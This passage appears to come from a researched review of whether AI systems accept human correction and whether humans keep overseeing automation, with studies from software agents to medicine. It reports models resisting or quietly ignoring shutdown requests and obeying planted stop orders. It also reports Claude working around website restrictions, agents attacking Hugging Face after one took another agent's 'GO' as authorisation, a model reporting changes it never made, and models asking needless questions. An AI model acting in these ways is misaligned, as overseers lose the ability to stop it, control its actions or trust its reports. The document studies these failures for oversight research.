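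These results apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button and ranks outcomes only by what else happens. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this ignores the effect of a request to stop. Such a request is evidence that continuing may do harm, and a system that gives weight to people's wishes may prefer to comply even when everything else would be the same. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it has found, but drops it when told to.

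Thornley had considered training agents to avoid tampering, but doubted anyone could confirm that the aversion was general and strong enough. The two therefore disagree mainly about how reliably training makes agents respect a request to stop. Answering that question requires evidence from real models.

### Tests in which people tell models to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report the best-known test in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, first published in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95%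 of the time.

Instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance much more in some models than in others. One such instruction cut the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that it applied even if the task was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when it took priority over every other instruction. Across their tests, Schlatter and colleagues found interference rates as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

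One objection is that the models had conflicting instructions and simply put finishing the task first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) told three leading models explicitly what complying with the shutdown involved, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which should have made resistance more likely if the models had a drive for self-preservation. They thought that resistance could return in a modified version of the test, even with clear instructions.

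Their explanation weakens the case that these models valued their own survival, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, because a nurse or trader who tells a system to stop is unlikely to add that the order outranks all earlier ones. The study is also limited evidence about resistance in general. Thorstad points out that it used a single task in which carrying on did no significant harm, and that the failures under explicit instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models.

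*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026 and reduced one source of ambiguity. The researchers inserted stop requests into records of AI agents working on software tasks and observed how the models responded. The requests took six forms, including a plain order to stop, a notice that another system had failed, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget, which limits how much text it can process. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

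Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on a standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The next table gives results for the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, so stopping was the wrong response.

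| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

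The table shows why a single compliance rate can mislead. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests but also most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 ignored almost every planted request but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check signatures, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. In the off-switch game's terms, an order of unknown origin resembles the judgement of a person who often errs, so confirming its origin gives the system more reason to comply.

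Confirming that a signature was genuine did not always prevent failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had done so, although these made up less than 1% of all responses there. Some responses included statements that the task came first, or that the model had nearly finished. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% for requests near the start of the record to 6.1% for those near the end. Kimi's response to one token-budget warning was that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

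Overseers may not notice such failures. In 77% of the noncompliant responses in tests without a signature check, the agent did not stop, but it also did not refuse or ask for a delay. Software that checks only for open refusals would miss most of these failures.

Biyani and colleagues recorded a model's response to one request and blocked any commands it proposed, so they did not test whether a real process would stay shut down. Their agents also had no opportunity to prevent the request, and an agent that persuaded its operator not to make the request would have scored perfectly. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated the programming and command-line transcripts as more likely to be evaluations (average scores of 0.95 or more) than the developer sessions (0.79).

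### Restrictions and machine-written text

Systems can also discount human input when nobody has told them to stop. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

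These incidents are more realistic than a constructed shutdown test because the websites were real. But on their own they do not show how often such behaviour happens, which would require a count of the times Claude met a restriction and respected it. Records of public incidents have a related weakness. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 cases of AI harm, and a system can resist a stop only if someone attempts one.

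AI systems could also discount human input by favouring text written by machines. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between consumer products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a language model. They tended to choose the options that a language model had described. This could matter when an agent compares a human colleague's written objection with another program's summary. But the study did not test how models respond to correction, and the models it used, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

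### Models that give way too easily

A system that accepts every correction is also unsafe, because some people who correct it will be mistaken or dishonest. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models accepted wrong corrections and whether they rejected right ones. For each model, they selected questions it consistently got right and questions it consistently got wrong. Simulated users then argued for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second. The users disagreed plainly, claimed authority, repeated themselves or cited a source the model could not look up.

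To separate good judgement from mere stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. If *H* is the share of valid corrections a model accepts and *F* is the share of invalid ones it accepts, its ability to tell them apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A compliant model that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 80% of invalid ones scores about 0.4. A stubborn model that accepts 10% and 5% scores about the same, even though it rarely gives up a correct answer. A model that accepts 60% and 10% scores about 1.5.

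Only the two GPT-6 models in the study were good at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. Citations that a model could not check made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and made four worse at making this distinction. More forceful wording had little further effect. Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change an answer only when a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. This mainly affected how often the models gave way, and made only one better at distinguishing valid corrections from invalid ones.

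The same models did better when a clear rule governed their actions. In a second experiment, they worked as customer-support agents and could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. The smallest, Ministral 3B, broke it mainly when users claimed authority. Ministral 8B reported changes it had not made. Such a false report would be especially harmful after a genuine correction, because the overseer would believe the system had changed its behaviour.

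Bad advice can also come from other AI models. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, avoiding scams in online listings, and choosing a secure repair for faulty code. A second AI model offered suggestions at each step. Malicious suggestions lowered the average success rate by about 41 percentage points, while helpful ones raised it by about 20. Results for individual models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each of the other two kinds. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate, for instance, fell by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

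The models could often tell good suggestions from bad ones. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate a suggestion's value before acting on it, they reliably gave helpful advice higher estimates, so the weakness was partly in how they used those estimates. A program that used the estimates to decide when to follow the adviser restored much of the lost performance and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

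Robinson and colleagues connect their study to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had concluded in its written reasoning that it should not attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a short deadline. Although that agent had no authority to override a limit set by people, the first agent treated the message as authorisation in its reasoning and went ahead.

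Models can also defer by asking too many questions. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five small models that sometimes asked which item a user meant when only one fitted the request. Four of them asked on more than 80% of such requests, even though measurements of their internal activity indicated that they had correctly registered the request as clear. Needless questions rarely cause a wrong action, but they use up attention a supervisor needs for real errors.

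### How far the evidence reaches into medicine, finance and defence

There is little direct evidence from the three sectors. The experiments described here used maths problems, software tasks, quiz questions, online shopping and customer support. None involved a clinician correcting a model's diagnosis, a trader cancelling its orders or a military operator calling off an engagement. Their failure rates cannot be assumed to apply in those sectors, where systems have different tools and instructions and unfinished work may be much more urgent.

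Many systems now in use in these sectors have little capacity to resist correction. Thornley makes this point about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which presumably has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them. The same is probably true of a program that grades photographs of the retina, or one that places orders by fixed rules. If such a system does not respond to correction, the more likely causes are its design and the people in charge of it.

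The concern is greater for language-model agents with access to patient records, trading accounts or military planning software. A useful test of a hospital agent would include corrections from clinicians, both right and wrong, and orders from people with no authority to give them. If every correction were valid, an agent that obeyed anyone would get a perfect score.

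## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Even a system that accepts every valid correction depends on a person to notice its errors. As the system proves reliable, the person checks it less often or less closely, even if nobody intends this. The person then finds fewer errors, so the system appears better than it is and there seems to be even less reason to check.

As with the approval rates of AI agents, overseers cannot tell from their own records whether the system has improved or their checking has got worse. They can find out only from another source, such as an accident or an independent audit.

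### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents existed. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop monitoring equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault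 by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the process is beyond control.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when a plant has installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can then check whether the results look acceptable, but not each decision as it happens.

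Taking over is difficult because skills deteriorate without use and the operator lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in during an emergency does not have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

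### The founding experiments

*Ironies of Automation* drew on other people's studies and did not test its claims. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested in a laboratory how well people monitor automation. Forty people used a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. In others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

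After about 20 minutes, people caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. One of the constant routines had low reliability, so predictability seems to matter as well as accuracy. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so they were able to see the failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention. No session ran longer than half an hour, so these results do not refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

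In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those that need manual work, and that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of this shift. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the review found bias to be worse when, among other conditions, an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis, or doesn't show how confident it is in each case. The paper also cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias among people with only one task, particularly in medical diagnosis. Competition for attention is therefore one cause of the problem but not a necessary one.

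Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students each ran eight simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick and responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

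The aid gave no alert for six events. People who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while people without it missed 0.18, or 3%. These are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed it on an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. These are errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Only one participant made no such errors, and 23% followed the aid every time.

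The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The averages imply that people with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88.

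The experiment also complicates the loop described at the start of this section. The aid alerted the aided participants to 94% of events, but on average they believed it alerted them to only 81%, and they still missed far more than the unaided group. People can evidently stop checking a system they do not consider especially reliable.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations: people use the system's output to save the effort of looking for evidence, or they trust the system more than its record warrants. Skitka and colleagues favoured the first, and found in later work that believing computers are superior was only weakly related to errors of commission. In their earlier study, where the contrary evidence was easy to see, such beliefs had strongly predicted these errors. Effort may therefore matter more when evidence is hard to get, and trust when it is easy to see.

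Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at readily available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Correction therefore fails at noticing the error in the weak form and at judging it in the strong form. A more prominent warning might help with the weak form but would do little about the strong one, because the person already knows of the evidence.

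Experience does not reliably protect against either form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut the engine down despite contrary cockpit indicators, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a later study, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Physicians have made similar errors in trials.

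### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who starts missing errors may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which Basta and colleagues applied to AI models, separates the two. Sensitivity is the *d*′ of their study, with *H* now the share of errors the reviewer catches and *F* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly objects to. The threshold, *λ*, is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer objects to it. In the same notation,

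*λ* = −*z*(*F*)

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also fewer errors caught.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. Its reviewer at first catches 80% of the errors and objects to 5% of the correct outputs, but months later catches only 30% of the errors. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of objections that are right |
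|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2.5 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 2.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1.1 | 3 | 50 | 6% |

In the second and third rows, seven errors get through instead of two. But a manager who looked only at how often the reviewer's objections were right would think the reviewer in the second row had improved enormously. That reviewer can still recognise errors but needs a reason to speak up more often. The reviewer in the third row objects to good work as often as before, and may need training or rest.

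The rarity of errors is itself a reason to raise the threshold. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *M* the cost of missing an error and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The threshold that keeps the total cost lowest is

*λ* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) ln[(1 − *p*)*A* / (*pM*)]

In signal detection theory, the evidence a reviewer should require before flagging an output rises as errors become rarer, because nearly everything that looks suspicious then turns out to be correct. Suppose missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell errors from correct outputs, stays at 2.5. A reviewer who sets the threshold to minimise expected harm catches about 90% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong. That falls to about 63% when 1% are wrong and about 27% when 0.1% are wrong, even though the reviewer is no less skilled or careful.

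The number of missed errors still falls, from about 10 per 1,000 outputs to about four and then to fewer than one. The overall result can therefore become safer even as reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. But reviewers contribute less to that safety, and an organisation that assumes they catch 90% of errors will overestimate the protection they provide.

The formula assumes that the reviewer's sensitivity stays constant, but it may fall too. Long stretches without errors make it hard to stay attentive, as Bainbridge described, and give the reviewer little practice in recognising errors. Developers may also remove the obvious errors first, leaving those that look much like correct work.

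### How much checking is due

These calculations support an objection to the concept of complacency. Checking takes time, so people should check a reliable system less than an unreliable one. A missed error does not prove that someone was complacent, since even a sensible checking policy lets some errors through. Calling someone complacent therefore requires a standard for how much they should have checked.

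Costs can supply one. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 200 minutes to put right. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × 0.8 × 200 > 1

which means an error rate above about one in 160. Someone who stops checking a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs is then using time well, while someone who stops checking one that errs once in 100 is complacent. If the harm from an uncaught error is equivalent to 5,000 minutes of work, checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of one in 4,000, and both should have continued.

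Jovchevski and colleagues accept that bias implies a standard, and this limits what they count as bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be biased if the instruments contradict it, but is not biased if no contrary evidence is available. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. In those cases, whoever set the workload is at fault, and the discounting of human input results from the design.

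The laboratory experiments partly answer the objection. Skitka's participants knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, so following the aid when the two disagreed was a mistake by the standard they had been given. Checking was also feasible, since the group without the aid missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to report. But the students had to divide their attention between tasks and were not told how serious different errors would be, so the experiment cannot show how much attention each task deserved.

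Another reply is that people can only know a system's error rate if someone keeps checking. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches every error needs to check about 3,000 outputs in a row without finding one. A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors needs to check about 10,000. Checks that aren't worth an individual's time may still be worthwhile for the organisation, because they also show whether the system has got worse. An individual who skips them is behaving reasonably, but fewer checks mean fewer errors are found, which gives people less reason to check.

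People can also check too much or reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a system after seeing it err, even though it outperforms them. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. A study that measures only missed errors cannot detect excessive checking or the rejection of good advice.

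### Approval fatigue among users of AI agents

A very large number of people now face these questions because they use AI agents that write software, and many of these agents ask permission before they run a command. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the user must pursue a goal while supervising the agent, which is the condition that produced complacency in the 1993 simulation. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when a person must approve many requests in a row and nearly all are harmless.

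The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026 according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be safe. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presented for approval is more telling. It suggests that people do engage when asked what they want done, although some rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error. Approving a plan can also replace later checks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

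To find out what people miss when they review permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

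The decline fits approval fatigue, though part of it may be because people who had long sessions differed from those who had short ones. Fatigue within a session is the smaller part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Many may have brought the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have cared less because the code was not their own. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless commands that testers refused, so the results don't show whether testers needed strong evidence of danger before refusing a command or were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

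The vendor's results also cover an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, and nearly 15% of those it blocked. The person and the program therefore tended to miss the same commands, and shared errors of this kind reduce the value of a second opinion. Anthropic used these findings to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Gomes and McPeak, writing for another company that offers automated review, also report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

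Many users had already removed permission requests themselves. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. These users are still formally in charge of the agent, but they are now "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", or out of it if they are not watching.

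It is less clear what they do after that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for moments when they need to step in.

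The figures are evidence against the simplest version of the complacency account, in which people stop supplying input. But more frequent interruptions do not show that users catch more errors, because nobody independently checked which turns contained one. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users notice such problems because they hold up the work. If a dangerous command runs smoothly, no delay alerts them, and the command may already have run by the time they interrupt.

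## Medicine: wrong advice accepted and unused skills lost

A clinician can read an AI system's advice carefully and still fail to see that it is wrong. Judging the advice, the second step of the correction path, is hard because doctors most want help with the cases they cannot easily judge themselves. In experiments, doctors at every level of experience have followed wrong suggestions. One study suggests that regular work with AI makes doctors worse at finding disease without it, though a newer trial found no lasting loss. Even so, in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it.

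### Wrong advice for doctors with AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects doctors who know that AI makes mistakes. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to the other half. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

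Three physicians who did not know which version a participant had seen scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

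The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained an error. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. If physicians who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. Doctors might do just as badly with the same wrong advice from a textbook or a colleague, in which case the problem would not be a bias towards machines. To test for such a bias, researchers would have to give physicians identical wrong advice, tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and check whether the first group did worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment, in which the wrong advice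 reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source they thought it had.

That result supports the objection, but it affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger. If doctors have difficulty judging any advice on an uncertain case, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI may do little. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake misleads only the few doctors who ask.

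The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of the first group's good advice on all six cases rather than harm from the second group's wrong advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. As Sánchez notes, it shows only that the training did not prevent the effect in these physicians.

The simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how much a baseline can matter when measuring the effect of wrong AI advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians' diagnoses matched it 56.9% of the time if they saw it and 40.4% of the time if they didn't. About seven in ten of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, because doctors and the model found the same cases hard. The advice accounted for the other 16.5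 percentage points.

Clinicians may accept an AI recommendation even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists did not rely much on AI advice, but relied on it more when it was correct. The difference may be because the dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty.

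Clinicians may also not know that the advice has influenced them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were linked to misleading AI advice. In interviews, all of them denied having been misled. A hospital therefore has to check for over-reliance by comparing staff decisions with correct answers, because staff may not be able to report it themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used this kind of comparison to test a behavioural nudge.

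### Mammograms with false suggestions

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the best-known evidence on whether experience protects radiologists from accepting wrong advice. Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

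The last column of the table combines the two results in the proportions of those 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the very experienced ones were wrong on more than half of the images with a false suggestion. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that because they rejected some right suggestions as well as following wrong ones. The most experienced group scored barely higher, so its judgement about when to disagree added almost nothing to its accuracy.

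These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because no patient's health depended on the readings and an AI wrong on 30% of images would be far worse than those in clinical use. A radiologist who rarely sees a false suggestion might follow it more readily, or might spot it more easily because it stands out. The experiment did not test which is more likely. It also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without AI.

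A later eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, had that baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers were less likely to find a cancer when the AI left it unmarked, the same kind of omission that Skitka's students made when their aid raised no alert. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

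Limiting AI to senior staff would have a drawback, because the junior staff most harmed by its wrong suggestions may also benefit most from its correct ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI assistance.

### Advice that is hard to check

How easily a clinician can check advice depends on its form. If software marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can inspect it in seconds. But checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model may take much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the explanation.

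Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice that is mostly right. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure which. If they could not tell when the model was right, they had the same problem as doctors who accept wrong advice, and urging them to be more sceptical could make their results worse.

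Individual clinicians cannot detect some of an AI model's failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they may notice that many are false, but they cannot work out how often the model misses sepsis. That requires someone to compare the model's output with the outcomes of many patients.

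### Skills that go unused

The studies so far concern doctors who have the AI's advice in front of them. Doctors whose skills had faded would be less able to correct the AI, even when they distrusted it. The best-known evidence of skill fade comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

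The study compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI software was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other causes are possible because everyone moved from the first period to the second at the same time, so the season, the workload or the mix of patients could have changed along with the software. Doctors might also have used the AI for patients they thought likely to have growths, leaving lower-risk patients for the examinations without it.

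In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found sizeable polyps in about 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in about 30% of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, a change in patients alone would produce a six-point fall only if more than a fifth of all patients switched from the first group to the second. Budzyń and colleagues would probably have noticed such a shift, and the fall persisted when they adjusted for other factors. But adjustment cannot account for a difference that nobody recorded, and several small changes could add up. A firmer test would randomly choose which endoscopists get AI, then have all of them do some examinations without it. If only those given AI got worse, the season and the patients could not be the reason.

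The Norwegian trial is the closest to a replication. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

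| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while they had AI. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The experienced group's results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. It also had no comparison group that never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues note the same weakness in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

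The two main studies may both be right, since they measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It would then be more a habit of searching less thoroughly than a loss of skill. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software.

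Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for oversight. When software fails, doctors, like the Polish group, must work without it before they have had months of unaided practice to recover. Hospitals could guard against this by scheduling regular examinations without AI and tracking the results, which would also reveal any decline early.

### How the Swedish trial kept human readers

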